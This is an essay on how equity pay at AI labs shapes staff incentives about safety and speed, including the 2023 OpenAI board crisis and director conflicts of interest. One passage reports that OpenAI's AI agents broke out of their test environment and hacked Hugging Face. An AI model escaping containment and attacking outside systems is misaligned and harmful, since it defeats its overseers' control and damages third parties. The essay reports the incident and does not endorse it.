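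Hochberg and Lindsey (2010), in *Incentives, Targeting, and Firm Performance*, studied stock options for employees below executive level. Successful companies might just be more generous with options, which would make a simple comparison misleading, so they used instrumental variables, a statistical method for isolating differences in option awards that the company's own success didn't cause. Their data covered companies in the main US stock indexes for large, medium and small companies from 1997 to 2004, according to *New Study Shows Broad-Based Stock Option Plans Improve Performance*, a summary by the employee-ownership organisation NCEO. They classed 44% of the companies as having broad plans, roughly those where at least half the value of the options went to the lower-ranking 90% of staff.

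Hochberg and Lindsey measured how much the average employee's options gained when the share price rose. Moving from the 25th to the 75th percentile on this measure raised return on assets (yearly profit as a percentage of assets) by 0.17 percentage points. Stronger option incentives went with better performance at companies with broad plans, but with worse performance at companies without them. The benefit appeared only in the half of the companies with fewer employees.

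The likely reason is free riding. Somebody who works harder in a company of 20 people can noticeably raise the value of their own shares, but in a company of 20,000 nearly all the benefit goes to other people, so a selfish employee may as well let them do the work.

Kim and Ouimet (2014), in *Broad-Based Employee Stock Ownership*, found a similar pattern in employee stock ownership plans, which give shares to staff across a company. Plans that held less than 5% of the shares benefited both staff and shareholders at companies with a moderate number of employees. The effects were weaker at companies with too many employees to prevent free riding. Some larger plans also raised productivity and pay, but their average effect was small because companies often set them up for reasons other than motivating employees.

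David Aboody, Nicole Bastian Johnson and Ron Kasznik studied option repricing, in which a company lowers the exercise price of options after its share price has fallen far below it, so that the options are worth having again. They found that options improved performance when executives held them, but found no evidence of this for other employees, according to Innovations Report's *Stock Options Improve Executive Performance but Have Minimal Effect on Rank-and-File Workers*. This is hard to reconcile with Hochberg and Lindsey's result, though an effect that exists only in smaller companies might not show up in a different sample.

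None of these companies closely resembled Anthropic. Anthropic has about 5,300 employees, and their options and unvested units alone make up about 15% of the company, counting all options, units and reserved shares. In Hochberg and Lindsey's sample, the average employee's incentive was about $760. If that means the gain from a 1% rise in the share price, which is the usual measure, the figure for Anthropic's average employee at the IPO would be about $440,000. By their estimate, an incentive that large would add more than 170 percentage points to Anthropic's return on assets, which is absurd. At some point more stock must stop making people work harder, and it may make them rich enough to retire.

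Free riding may also be less of a problem at an AI lab than its headcount suggests, because a few dozen researchers can make a large difference to a new model and can see one another's work. The bigger problem is that these studies measured profit, productivity and pay, which stock could improve while drawing attention away from safety. Similarly, the teachers in Holmstrom and Milgrom's example might raise test scores while neglecting what the tests don't measure.

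### Whether stock makes staff favour speed

Critics of stock pay at AI labs can argue that it will lead staff to press for faster releases, even when caution would be better for everyone else. In this argument, staff have much of their wealth in one company, investors will pay more for its shares if it releases better models sooner, and staff can influence the timing.

The claim about wealth is easy to support. Fore puts Anthropic employees' combined holdings at $232 billion at the IPO price, or about $44 million each. At least 400 early hires have $100 million or more, so most employees probably have less than the average. The total is also very close to the value of employees' options and unvested units, some of which they will lose if they leave early. Even so, an employee with $44 million of stock who sold the permitted 10% on the first day would have about $40 million left in Anthropic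 stock.

Investors may not always reward speed. A lab that slows down alone may lose customers and researchers to its rivals, but it may not if they slow down too. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares the labs' position to the prisoner's dilemma, a puzzle in which each side does better by acting selfishly but both would do better by cooperating. Suppose two labs' shares are each worth $100 while both race. If one slows alone, its price falls to $80 and its rival's rises to $120. If both slow, accidents become less likely and both prices rise to $105. Each lab's share price is higher if it races, whatever the other does, but holders of both stocks would gain from an agreement to slow down.

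This matters for interpreting the open letter that AI company staff published in July 2026. It had 1,224 signatures from frontier lab employees, according to the blogger thezvi in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, and it asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI development. The signers included Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, and Shengjia Zhao, chief scientist of Meta's AI lab, as Metz and Ghaffary report in *More than 1,100 workers of AI firms calls on US govt*. OpenAI and Anthropic both welcomed the letter, according to Gold (2026) in *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*.

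The letter, signed by more than a thousand people, asked for the means to slow down later, not for a slowdown now. It also said that competition kept any company from slowing alone. A slowdown could cost the signers a great deal of money, but a shareholder in the example above could sign the letter for purely financial reasons. The letter is good evidence that many staff are worried, but weak evidence that they would accept a loss on their own stock.

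In September 2026, with both Anthropic and OpenAI planning to list within a year, some employees went further and privately urged top executives to pause development until proper safeguards were in place, according to The Irish Times' *‘Gambling with our lives’* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times report. The timing suggests that owning stock does not reliably make staff press for speed. But employees who were happy with the pace had no need to campaign, so these appeals don't show how common the wish for a pause was.

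#### What shareholders lose in a disaster

Shareholders lose money if a rushed model causes a disaster, so even a purely selfish shareholder may want some caution. In the earlier example, suppose releasing the model immediately risks an accident that would make the shares worthless, and the delay would remove that risk. Each share is worth $100 multiplied by the chance of no accident if the company releases immediately, and $80 if it delays. A shareholder who cares only about the average result should prefer the delay if the risk is above 20%. If the delay would cost only $5 a share, the threshold falls to 5%.

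These are very high risks for a society to accept. Shareholders can accept them because they can't lose more than their shares are worth. If an accident at a $1.5 trillion company did $5 trillion of damage, at least $3.5 trillion of it would fall on other people. The employee with the $90 options would accept even more risk. If they had to exercise immediately, a delay would make their options worthless, so they would prefer release unless an accident were certain.

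Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, said publicly in September that AI had a greater than 10% chance of killing all humans within the next decade. Someone who believes that has a strong reason to want caution whether or not they own stock. But if they also think rival labs would continue anyway, they may doubt that a delay at their own company would save anyone.

OpenAI has shown that a lab will sometimes accept a delay. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused parts of its frontier-model development after its AI agents broke out of their test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face. But the incident had already happened, and OpenAI could have lost customers if there had been another. An expensive delay over a danger the public hadn't heard about would be a harder test of a lab's willingness to slow down.

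#### How much one employee can change

Free riding makes the financial argument much weaker for most staff than for founders and senior executives. If arguing against the delay would reduce its chance by one in a thousand, the employee who stands to lose $200,000 would gain only $200 on average by speaking up, which is hardly enough to justify annoying a manager. A co-founder with $19.9 billion of stock would lose about $4 billion from a 20% fall and might well be able to decide the matter.

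Free riding discourages warnings too, so employees who don't push for speed may not urge caution either. An engineer who delays a launch to investigate a fault may get a bad performance review, while everyone benefits from a safer model.

Stock can also affect people's judgment without their intending it. Somebody with millions of dollars at stake may find it easier to believe that the latest model is safe, and may say so sincerely. Paying everyone in cash wouldn't fully solve this, since people also want to keep a good salary and their colleagues' respect. But unlike a $300,000 salary, $44 million of stock rises in value when investors like a product launch.

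#### Recruits who care about the mission

AI labs also try to hire people who aren't motivated mainly by money. According to Nolan (2026) in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*, most of Anthropic's early employees came from the AI safety community, and its founders left OpenAI mainly because they thought its leaders weren't taking safety seriously enough. These early hires also tend to have the most stock. The people with the greatest financial reason to favour speed may therefore be the ones who worry most about it, and it's hard to predict which motive will influence them more.

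Later recruits joined a company that was already famous for making its staff rich. Anthropic reportedly asks candidates in interviews how they would feel if it gave up its AI ambitions for safety reasons and the stock fell to zero (Fore, 2026, *Anthropic’s potential $2 trillion IPO could turn staff into millionaires*). One candidate wrote on an anonymous forum that they had admitted they wouldn't be happy. The question probably puts some people off, but it can't do much to identify those who care mostly about money, because the desired answer is obvious and anyone can give it. Some candidates reportedly pay more than $4,000 for coaching before they apply.

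Caring about a mission doesn't always make people cautious. An employee who plans to give their fortune to charity may want a high share price just as much as one who plans to spend it. Other employees believe the world will be safer if their own lab stays ahead. Qureshi reports that a few researchers at frontier labs, interviewed off the record, were indifferent to a future in which AIs run things, or even preferred it.

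Anthropic's leadership faces the same tension. On the day of the listing, Amodei promised that the company would pace its work, "taking as long as is necessary" to be confident that its systems were safe. The shares still closed well above the IPO price. Investors may have thought that caution would be profitable, or doubted that it would slow the company much. Amodei told CNBC that AI had made it possible to drive at 200 miles an hour instead of 60, and that Anthropic might choose 90, which is still 50% faster than before. The Los Angeles Times reports that the nonprofit Model Evaluation and Threat Research recently found that Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as quickly as a year earlier. In *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026), critics told NPR that being a public company would test Amodei's promise.

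#### What cashed-out wealth allows

Selling stock gives employees more freedom to disagree with their managers. A long-serving employee with $900,000 in cash and little stock left could live for years without a salary and would lose little if the share price fell. The first million dollars adds the most freedom because it can pay for a home or a long period out of work. An employee with $4 million in the bank and $40 million of locked-up stock can already afford to be sacked, but may still find it painful to lose $8 million because the company delayed a model.

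Critics of the labs who want staff to speak up about safety should probably welcome early tender offers and short lock-ups. But rich employees can also afford to leave, and those who leave no longer help decide what the company releases. In September, Pamela Mishkin, a former OpenAI employee, announced the Coalition of Concerned AI Staff, a group that wants to help workers hold companies to their safety commitments. In the announcement, Mishkin encouraged people who were staying in their jobs to ask "how to use your leverage in staying". An engineer acting alone has little leverage, but several hundred who threaten to resign together could leave a lab unable to build its next model.

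## The staff revolt at OpenAI in November 2023 and the part money played

OpenAI's nonprofit board fired Altman on a Friday in November 2023. By Monday evening, more than 700 of about 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the directors resigned. Altman was back in charge by Tuesday night. Neither the staff nor the investors could vote on who sat on the board, so the directors could formally have ignored both.

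Much of what outsiders know about the events of November 2023 comes from *Musk v. Altman*, the lawsuit in which Elon Musk, an OpenAI co-founder, accused the company and its leaders of abandoning its nonprofit mission. The exhibits include private texts and emails, and several of the people involved testified under oath. GeekWire, whose reporter reviewed more than 200 of the documents, cautions that Musk's side selected them to support its case and that they are only a partial record.

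### How a threat to leave gives staff power

Employees who can't vote a director out may still be able to force one out by threatening to resign. The threat works when the staff account for most of the company's value, can act together, and have other jobs to go to.

OpenAI's value lay mostly in its staff. It ran its models on Microsoft's computers, and Microsoft held a licence to its technology. If the researchers and engineers had resigned, the board would have been left with models that Microsoft could also use and few people who could build better ones.

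Acting together is harder, because each employee needs to know whether the others will resign too. Suppose a lab is worth $86 billion with its staff and $20 billion without them. If everybody resigns, $66 billion of value disappears, and most boards would do a great deal to prevent that. But an engineer who resigns alone gives up a good job and hardly changes the lab's value. A letter that collects names helps, because employees can see how many colleagues have already signed, and signing is much safer once hundreds have.

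Staff also need another job to go to, or the board can expect them to give in first. They don't have to want that job, as long as the directors believe enough of them would take it.

### From the firing to Altman's return

Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist and one of its directors, had been considering Altman's removal for at least a year. According to the *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript*, a partial record of testimony from October 2025, he was waiting until most of the board was "not obviously friendly" with Altman. That happened after several directors left. At the other directors' request, he then sent them a 52-page memo that accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of setting executives against one another. Most of the screenshots in it came from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer. Sutskever sent the memo in a disappearing email because he feared a leak.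 He didn't send it to Altman because he thought Altman would "find a way to make" the board's discussions "disappear".

The board voted 4–0 to fire Altman, as Piedmont Exedra (2026) reported from the trial. The four directors were Sutskever, Toner, the technology entrepreneur Tasha McCauley, and Adam D'Angelo, the founder of the question-and-answer site Quora.

At noon Pacific time on Friday 17 November, the board told Altman he was fired. Its terse public statement said this was because he had not been "consistently candid in his communications with the board". Murati had warned Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, only 10 to 15 minutes earlier, GeekWire reports. The board also removed Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, as a director, and he quit the company within hours. So did Pachocki, then head of research, and a handful of other researchers. Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology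 officer, wrote that weekend that a "whole horde" of employees had contacted Altman and Brockman to pledge their loyalty and say they would resign.

The firing came at a bad time for employees hoping to sell equity. The investment firm Thrive Capital was leading a tender offer that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion. The offer was in its final stages but hadn't closed, according to Reuters' *OpenAI's $86 billion share sale in jeopardy after Altman firing*, which cites The Information. Fortune (2023) reported that it was due to end at the beginning of December and that the buyers hadn't yet wired the money.

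#### The investors and the board look for a way out

OpenAI's investors wanted Altman back but had little legal power to insist on it. When they invested, OpenAI had asked them to accept the same obligation as its employees, that the founding charter "always comes first" (Fortune, 2023). The directors also had no duty to make money for investors, so a lawsuit would probably have been hard to win.

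On Saturday, Forbes reported that some investors planned to work with Microsoft to threaten lawsuits and withhold computing power, according to Fortune (2023). Fortune also cited a report in The Verge that the board had agreed in principle to resign and bring Altman back, but had then wavered and missed a 5 p.m. deadline for avoiding mass resignations. On Monday, venture capital investors were still considering legal action if Altman didn't return, according to *OpenAI's venture capital investors keeping legal action on the table* (Mathews, 2023).

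Microsoft and the venture investors both stood to gain from Altman's return to OpenAI. But if he stayed away, their interests conflicted, because a mass move of staff to Microsoft would have left the venture investors owning part of an almost empty company.

The directors were meanwhile discussing a merger with Anthropic. Sutskever testified that, on the Saturday or Sunday, Toner told the board about a proposal for Anthropic to merge with OpenAI and take over OpenAI's leadership. He didn't know which company had approached the other first. The directors then had a call with Anthropic's leaders, including Dario Amodei and his sister Daniela, who were excited about the idea but raised practical obstacles. The talks ended very quickly. Sutskever was "very unhappy" about the proposal, but recalled that the other directors were much more supportive and that Toner was the most supportive. This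 account relies on his memory of a chaotic weekend, and he had at one point supported removing Toner from the board. But he confirmed at the trial that the talks took place, according to Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026).

A merger with Anthropic would have given the board experienced leaders and a second group of researchers, so it might have reduced the harm from a walkout. It might also have provoked one, because many employees who had stayed at OpenAI when Anthropic's founders left had spent years competing with them.

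#### The letter

On Sunday the board replaced Murati, its first choice as interim chief executive, with Emmett Shear, co-founder of the streaming site Twitch. That night Microsoft's chief executive announced that Altman and Brockman, "together with colleagues", would join Microsoft to lead a new AI research team (Nadella, 2023, *A statement from Microsoft Chairman and CEO Satya Nadella*).

The staff letter followed on Monday. Its signers said they could not work for people who "lack competence, judgment and care for our mission and employees". They wrote that they "may choose to resign" and join Altman at Microsoft, and would do so "imminently" unless every director resigned and the board appointed two new lead independent directors. 6abc's *Sam Altman hired by Microsoft, OpenAI employees threaten to quit* also quotes the signers as saying that Microsoft had assured them of jobs for all OpenAI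 employees.

*OpenAI staff threaten to quit in favor of Microsoft* (Vance, Ludlow and Savov) reported about 600 signers, and *Sharks are circling OpenAI on the hunt for AI talent* (Jones, 2023) reported more than 700 by that evening. An OpenAI engineer later put the figure at 743 of 770 employees, according to ChannelNews' *Microsoft Matches Pay For All OpenAI Workers*. Sutskever was among the signers.

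The board didn't give in at once. The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023) reported, citing a person with direct knowledge of the negotiations, that the board was prepared to test whether employees would really quit. At a meeting after the firing, OpenAI's executives told the directors that the company would be destroyed if Altman didn't return, and that this would be inconsistent with its mission. Sutskever recalled that Toner replied, in effect, that destroying the company would be consistent with the mission.

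A threat to destroy a company has much less force against a director who thinks its destruction might be acceptable. But Microsoft's offer to hire the staff weakened the case for holding out, even for such a director. If the staff had moved there together, they would have kept building the same technology inside a company that answered to its shareholders. The board would have lost OpenAI without slowing the work much.

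#### The settlement

On Tuesday Altman and Microsoft's executives texted about who should join a new board. Microsoft had no seat on the board and, as one of its executives later testified, "zero voting rights". Even so, when Altman asked Nadella whether one candidate would be acceptable, Nadella replied "No", and Scott wrote "Strong strong no" about one person.

The two sides agreed on a board of Bret Taylor, Larry Summers and D'Angelo, with Altman as chief executive but not a director. Taylor would handle an investigation into the firing. Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, warned Altman that Summers, whom he called "so mercurial", would decide his future. Altman replied that he would accept this because he wanted to save the company. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board. The staff got most of what they had asked for, though they had demanded that every director go and D'Angelo stayed.

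### What Microsoft promised about equity

Scott made the offer public on Tuesday, when he wrote that Microsoft had a role that "matches your compensation" for any OpenAI employee who needed one. The Hill's *Microsoft offering to match compensation for OpenAI employees threatening to resign* quotes the post, which doesn't mention equity. Newsio (2023) noted that nobody yet knew whether the offer had conditions.

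For most staff, equity was worth more than salary. Base salaries typically started at $300,000, and equity packages were worth about $2 million over four years, or $500,000 a year, according to Best of AI's summary of a December 2023 Business Insider report. A promise to match only salaries would have covered well under half of a typical employee's pay.

By Saturday evening, Microsoft's lawyers had privately prepared the papers for a new subsidiary, Microsoft RAI Inc., short for Responsible Artificial Intelligence. GeekWire reports that Microsoft estimated it would cost about $25 billion to hire OpenAI's team and match their compensation and unvested equity, and that Nadella confirmed the figure in a deposition. Gulf News' *Microsoft boss 'proud' of profit-making OpenAI investment* (2026) gives the same figure but attributes it to one of OpenAI's co-founders. In that account, the subsidiary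 would have acquired the equity stakes of everyone who moved.

The difference between these accounts could have been worth a great deal to an employee. Suppose someone had a $2 million package, half of it vested, and OpenAI would be worth nothing if its staff left:

| Outcome | Vested equity | Unvested equity | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altman returns and OpenAI keeps its value | $1 million | $1 million | $2 million |
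| Staff leave and nobody replaces their equity | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Staff move and Microsoft matches unvested equity only | $0 | $1 million | $1 million |
| Staff move and Microsoft replaces all their equity | $1 million | $1 million | $2 million |

An employee who had been at OpenAI for four years might have had nothing left to vest, so a promise that covered only unvested equity would have been worthless to them.

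The size of the estimate suggests that Microsoft was considering more than unvested awards. Spread over 770 people, $25 billion is about $32 million each, while 770 packages of $2 million would total only about $1.5 billion. The rise in OpenAI's valuation and a few very large awards would explain some of the gap, but probably not all of it. Hemmadi (2026) reports in *Sutskever had US$4B stake in OpenAI during board coup* that Brad Lightcap, OpenAI's chief operating officer, was also discussing Sutskever's vested equity with Altman and Nadella by text that month. They would have had less reason to discuss it if Microsoft had meant to replace only unvested equity.

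Staff had no guarantee that Microsoft would match their compensation. Best of AI describes the agreement as verbal, and some employees thought Microsoft was unlikely to honour it.

The $25 billion was nearly twice the $13 billion Microsoft had invested in OpenAI, but less than a third of the $86 billion valuation in the tender offer. Microsoft already had rights to the technology, so hiring the staff for that price would have given it most of what made OpenAI valuable. Nadella still said in his deposition that hiring everyone was "definitely not my preferred thing", though he thought losing them to a competitor would be worse. Marc Benioff, the chief executive of the software company Salesforce, was already trying to recruit them, and Nadella testified that he also wanted to keep Altman and Brockman from starting a rival company or joining Google or Musk. "We wanted to hang on to the band,"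 he told the jury, according to Courthouse News' *Microsoft CEO calls OpenAI ‘amateur city’ in Musk-Altman feud*.

Microsoft's offer helped bring Altman back. After he returned, nobody needed to accept it, so Microsoft never had to spend the $25 billion.

### Whether staff signed to protect their equity

A cynical explanation of the letter is that the staff wanted their money. This explanation depends on four claims: a sale of their equity was pending, the firing endangered it, the signers considered this, and they wouldn't have signed otherwise. The evidence is weaker for each successive claim.

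The pending sale is well documented, and we can safely infer that the firing endangered it, though the strongest statements came from commentators. Fortune wrote that the deal was "as good as dead" without Altman. SemiAnalysis, a newsletter on the chip and AI industries, thought that the sale would no longer happen, and that it would have made key employees' profit participation units worth more than $10 million each. Neither quotes Thrive, but a buyer that hasn't yet paid has an obvious reason to reconsider when the company may be about to lose its staff.

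Some evidence suggests that signers thought about the money. DailyAI's *OpenAI employees confess to using open letter as a bargaining chip* (2023) reports that current and former employees told Business Insider they hadn't wanted to join Microsoft, partly because of its culture and partly because of what they might lose financially. This shows that some staff had their equity in mind, but not how many. It also explains why they hoped not to carry out the threat, but not necessarily why they made it.

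Wccftech, drawing on the same interviews, describes the threat to join Microsoft as a bluff to force the board to bring Altman back. This fits the financial explanation well, because the best outcome for anyone with OpenAI equity was Altman's return to an intact company, while leaving meant gambling on Microsoft's generosity. But an employee who only wanted the old boss and team back would have bluffed too.

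The claim that staff wouldn't have signed without money at stake is only an inference, and some evidence points against it. Pachocki and several other researchers resigned on the Friday night, before Microsoft had offered to match their compensation. They were prepared to leave with no guarantee about their equity, although people with their skills could be confident of finding well-paid work.

The number of signatures also counts against this claim. If the pending sale had been decisive, employees with nothing to sell should have been less willing to sign. If the 2023 offer had the same two-year rule as OpenAI's 2024 sale, many recent recruits couldn't have sold anything, yet about 96% of all employees signed. Recent recruits still had a financial motive, because their unvested equity would have been worthless if OpenAI collapsed. Only 27 people didn't sign, which is too few for a useful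 comparison with the signers.

Money probably made the letter easier to sign, but nothing in the court record or the press interviews establishes that the letter would have failed without the equity.

### Loyalty, silence, pressure and fear

Loyalty to Altman is the best explanation for the earliest threats to resign. Scott described them in an email to colleagues that weekend. His account was secondhand, but it is better evidence than a memory from years later. This loyalty is hard to separate completely from money, because staff could reasonably have seen Altman as the person who brought in the money for their research and made their equity valuable. Murati testified that in 2022 he told her OpenAI had to reach a revenue target to keep Microsoft's investment coming.

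The board's silence made Altman's case much easier to make. Employees had to weigh a chief executive they knew against a brief accusation with no examples. Nadella, whose company had invested $13 billion, testified that he couldn't get clear answers from the directors either, and suspected "jealousies". Secrecy let the board act before Altman could respond, but it also left the board with almost no support afterwards. Sutskever later called the process "rushed" and blamed the board's inexperience. He admitted that he hadn't spoken to several people his memo named as witnesses and had believed what Murati told him without checking it.

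The board's silence about the memo can't explain why Sutskever and Murati signed the staff letter. Sutskever had written the memo and Murati had supplied most of its screenshots, so they knew the case against Altman better than almost anyone, and 6abc lists both among the signers. Some other employees might have refused to sign if the directors had published the memo.

Peer pressure probably explains more of the later signatures than the early ones. Many employees felt pressed to sign, according to Best of AI's summary of the Business Insider report. Someone who refused was one of about 170 when the letter had 600 names, but one of 27 when it had 743. A commenter in the forum discussion *Why did OpenAI employees sign* compares the result to elections under communism, and says nobody would want to be on a short list of people who didn't like the boss if Altman returned. The commenter admits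 to having no data on OpenAI, but employees did have that incentive to sign. Signing committed them to little, since the letter said only that they "may" resign, while refusing could have damaged their careers.

Employees could also have feared the company's collapse for reasons unrelated to their equity, since they would have lost their colleagues, their computing power and perhaps years of work. Each person who prepared to leave made OpenAI less likely to survive, which gave the others another reason to go. Employees could also sign without abandoning the charter if they believed that OpenAI's work was good for humanity and agreed with the executives that destroying the company would betray its mission.

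### Why Sutskever fired Altman and then signed the letter

Sutskever wrote the memo, voted to fire Altman, and changed his mind only after the staff rebelled. Money alone doesn't explain his actions, because his enormous amount of OpenAI equity gave him a financial reason to side with Altman from the start.

He may have been willing to give up billions of dollars on principle, but his vote to remove Altman doesn't establish that, because he doesn't seem to have known how much he was risking. He testified that he hadn't expected employees "to feel strongly either way" about the removal. If he thought OpenAI would carry on much as before under another chief executive, he had no reason to expect a large loss.

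Musk's lawyer asked Sutskever directly about the money, and he answered that on the Saturday after the firing he "was not concerned" about losing his equity. He may have seen the danger differently by the time the letter appeared two days later. He also testified that he avoided the internet for most of the weekend and didn't know at first about Microsoft's plans. He must have learned something about them by Monday, since the letter he signed named Microsoft as where staff would go.

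At the trial he gave a different reason for changing sides. "I felt that had I not done this, the company would be destroyed," he said, according to Observer, and he called the decision a "Hail Mary", a last desperate attempt. The Irish Times reported that staff had also put him under growing pressure all weekend. Wanting to save OpenAI and wanting to save his own equity would each have led him to sign, so we can't tell from his signature which mattered more. The letter demanded that every director resign, including him, and he lost his seat on the board. He left OpenAI the following May.

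He also had a financial interest in OpenAI when he testified, and he thought the company was probably paying his legal fees. Both are reasons to be careful with his account. But he repeated under oath that Altman had a pattern of lying, which OpenAI would not have wanted the jury to hear.

#### How much his stake was worth

Press reports of the texts between Lightcap, Altman and Nadella put Sutskever's vested equity at $4 billion in November 2023. At the trial he said that his stake was worth about $5 billion in November 2025 and about $7 billion in May 2026. The figures are hard to reconcile, because OpenAI's valuation rose much faster than that:

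| Date | Reported stake | OpenAI's valuation | Stake as a percentage of valuation |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | $4 billion | $86 billion | 4.7% |
| November 2025 | $5 billion | $500 billion | 1.0% |
| May 2026 | $7 billion | $852 billion | 0.8% |

If he had kept 4.7% of the company, his stake would have been worth about $23 billion in November 2025. Dilution would have reduced it, but dilution alone could explain a fall to 1% only if OpenAI had issued more than three and a half new shares for every existing one. He may have sold some of his equity or given it away. The reorganisation of October 2025, which turned profit units into stock, may have changed the size of his claim. The $4 billion may also have been a rough number that Lightcap typed during a crisis.

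The deposition doesn't settle the matter. Sutskever's lawyer told him not to say what his equity was worth at the time of the firing or when he left. He said that the "amount" of his interest in OpenAI had increased since he left in May 2024. Taken literally, that would mean he hadn't reduced his holding since then, though he could have sold some earlier. But when the lawyer questioning him then asked about its value, he gave the same answer, so he may have meant dollars both times.

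Sutskever's testimony rules out some of the larger estimates. Calcalist's *Ilya Sutskever’s OpenAI equity could be worth $100 billion, court records reveal* divided the $4 billion by a company valuation of $29 billion, although employees were about to sell shares at a valuation of $86 billion. Its estimate is about 14 times the figure he gave the jury. Even if his stake in 2023 was worth well below $4 billion, he had far more to lose than almost anyone else who signed the letter.

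## Directors and executives with a financial stake and those without one

Sutskever had a very large stake in OpenAI when he voted to fire Altman. The three directors who voted with him apparently had none, because OpenAI barred its independent directors from holding a financial interest in the company (Fried and Reiter, *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, 2026). Within three days Sutskever had signed the staff letter asking for Altman's return, but the other three had not. This fits the idea that directors with no stake find it easier to resist pressure. But Sutskever gave another reason for changing sides, and four people are too few to show whether the idea is right.

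### What makes a director disinterested

Under Delaware law, a director can be disinterested in one decision but not in another. Broadly, a director is disinterested in a deal if they aren't a party to it, won't gain or lose from it in a way that other stockholders don't, and have no close relationship with anyone who will. The gain or relationship counts only if it's big enough to be likely to affect the director's judgment.

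A director can own billions of dollars of a company's stock and still be disinterested in most of its decisions, because the other stockholders gain or lose in proportion. The law mainly addresses directors who profit at the other owners' expense. People who want a board to protect a public mission worry instead that all the owners might profit together in ways that harm the public.

Independence means more than having no financial stake. When the attorneys general of Delaware and California agreed not to oppose OpenAI's 2025 reorganisation, they required most of OpenAI Group's directors to be independent, meaning that they aren't employees or managers and have no relationship or interest that could compromise their judgment. OpenAI Group's board decides who qualifies. Fried and Reiter report that under the earlier rules Altman, who was chief executive but held no equity, counted as an independent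 director.

A direct stake is equity in the company itself. An indirect stake is equity in something whose value depends on the company's decisions, such as a supplier or a colleague's investment fund. A personal tie is a friendship, a debt of gratitude or a shared career that makes it hard to vote against someone.

An indirect stake affects a director differently depending on what else they own. Suppose an AI company pays a chip supplier $100 million more than the chips are worth. A director who owns 1% of the AI company and 5% of the supplier loses about $1 million on the first stake and gains about $5 million on the second. A director with 5% of the supplier and no stake in the AI company gains about $5 million and loses nothing. Only a director who owns a larger percentage of the AI company than of the supplier has a financial reason to bargain for a lower price.

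### Greg Brockman's holdings

Brockman, OpenAI's president, had all three kinds of interest. On 4 May 2026 he testified in *Musk v. OpenAI* that his stake was worth almost $30 billion, The Indian Express reports. That is about 3.5% of OpenAI at its $852 billion valuation. According to Gulf News' *OpenAI co-founder under fire in Musk trial over $30 billion stake* (2026), he had invested none of his own money and had never made the $100,000 donation he pledged to the nonprofit in 2015.

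He also owned shares in the chipmaker Cerebras, including while OpenAI was planning to spend heavily on its chips, and he had argued that OpenAI should buy Cerebras or merge with it. When Musk's lawyers asked whether this was a conflict of interest, he replied that he had told colleagues about the investment, though not Musk directly, because "Elon is sometimes hard to get a hold of." Telling colleagues let them treat his advice with caution, but he could still profit if they took it. He also had a stake in Helion, a nuclear fusion start-up in which Altman has invested hundreds of millions of dollars.

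Brockman's personal financial tie to Altman dates from 2017, when Altman gave him a share, then worth $10 million, of the family office that manages Altman's investments. Altman mentioned this to Jared Birchall, who runs Musk's family office, and Birchall emailed Musk that Brockman would have "a greater allegiance to Sam" as a result. Musk forwarded the email to Brockman with two question marks. When Musk's lawyers asked Brockman in court about his loyalty to Altman, he answered that he might not "say it quite like that".

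Altman's $10 million gift was tiny compared with Brockman's $30 billion OpenAI stake, but Brockman had not yet received that stake when Altman made the gift. The gift mattered more once Altman became chief executive, because Brockman sat on the board that was supposed to supervise him. A share of the family office could also give Brockman an indirect stake in any companies it invested in that did business with OpenAI. The other directors left Brockman out of the call in which they fired Altman, perhaps because they expected him to take Altman's side.

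Musk's lawyers also used Brockman's private journal. In 2017 he wrote, "Financially, what will take me to $1B?" In another entry, he wrote that turning OpenAI into a for-profit company without Musk's knowledge would be "pretty morally bankrupt". He told the court he meant that he would struggle to face himself afterwards, though the change would still have helped the mission.

#### How Brockman answered

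Brockman testified that he received his stake in 2018, years before ChatGPT, when nobody knew whether OpenAI would succeed commercially. He said he took no part in the board vote that approved it, and that pay was "secondary to the mission", according to Daily Tribune's *Brockman reveals nearly $30-billion stake in OpenAI amid Musk lawsuit*. He also said the nonprofit now held more than $150 billion of equity.

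The award was worth far less when he received it, which is a good answer to any suggestion that he helped himself to $30 billion. His absence from the vote is a weaker answer, because it dealt only with the conflict over the award itself. He remained a director until November 2023, and almost every major decision after 2018 could make him richer or poorer. It would also help to know who voted, since approval from Altman, who had already given him a share of the family office, would be less reassuring than approval from directors with no tie to either man.

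The nonprofit also gained from OpenAI's growth, as its $150 billion in equity shows. But Brockman alone has about a fifth as much equity, and his answer doesn't establish that OpenAI needed to give insiders such large stakes in order to grow.

The journal is good evidence that Brockman wanted to be rich in 2017. But someone can want a billion dollars and also believe in a mission, and the entry doesn't show which he would choose if he couldn't have both.

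### Altman's lack of equity

Altman testified in May 2026 that he had no direct stake in OpenAI, only an indirect interest through Y Combinator, the start-up incubator he used to run, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* (2026). He also said he had given the nonprofit $3.75 million when it started.

In an interview that Vanity Fair published in October, Altman called turning down equity a mistake and a "big trust-destroying thing", because most people don't think about the world that way, as Dina reports in *Sam Altman says OpenAI will put its mission before its share price* (2026). Asked whether he did the job for power, he said that "would be closer to true", then explained that he wanted to do interesting and influential work and leave a mark. Later, at The New York Times' DealBook Summit, Brockman said he had urged Altman to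 take equity, and Altman replied, "I should have listened to Greg," according to NDTV Profit's *$30 Billion Mistake?*.

One reason to distrust chief executives without stock is that they don't lose money when shareholders do. Altman told Vanity Fair that OpenAI would put its mission first after going public, even if its shares fell a lot. Keeping that promise would cost him almost nothing personally, so it would be more convincing from Brockman, who would lose $6 billion if the price fell by a fifth.

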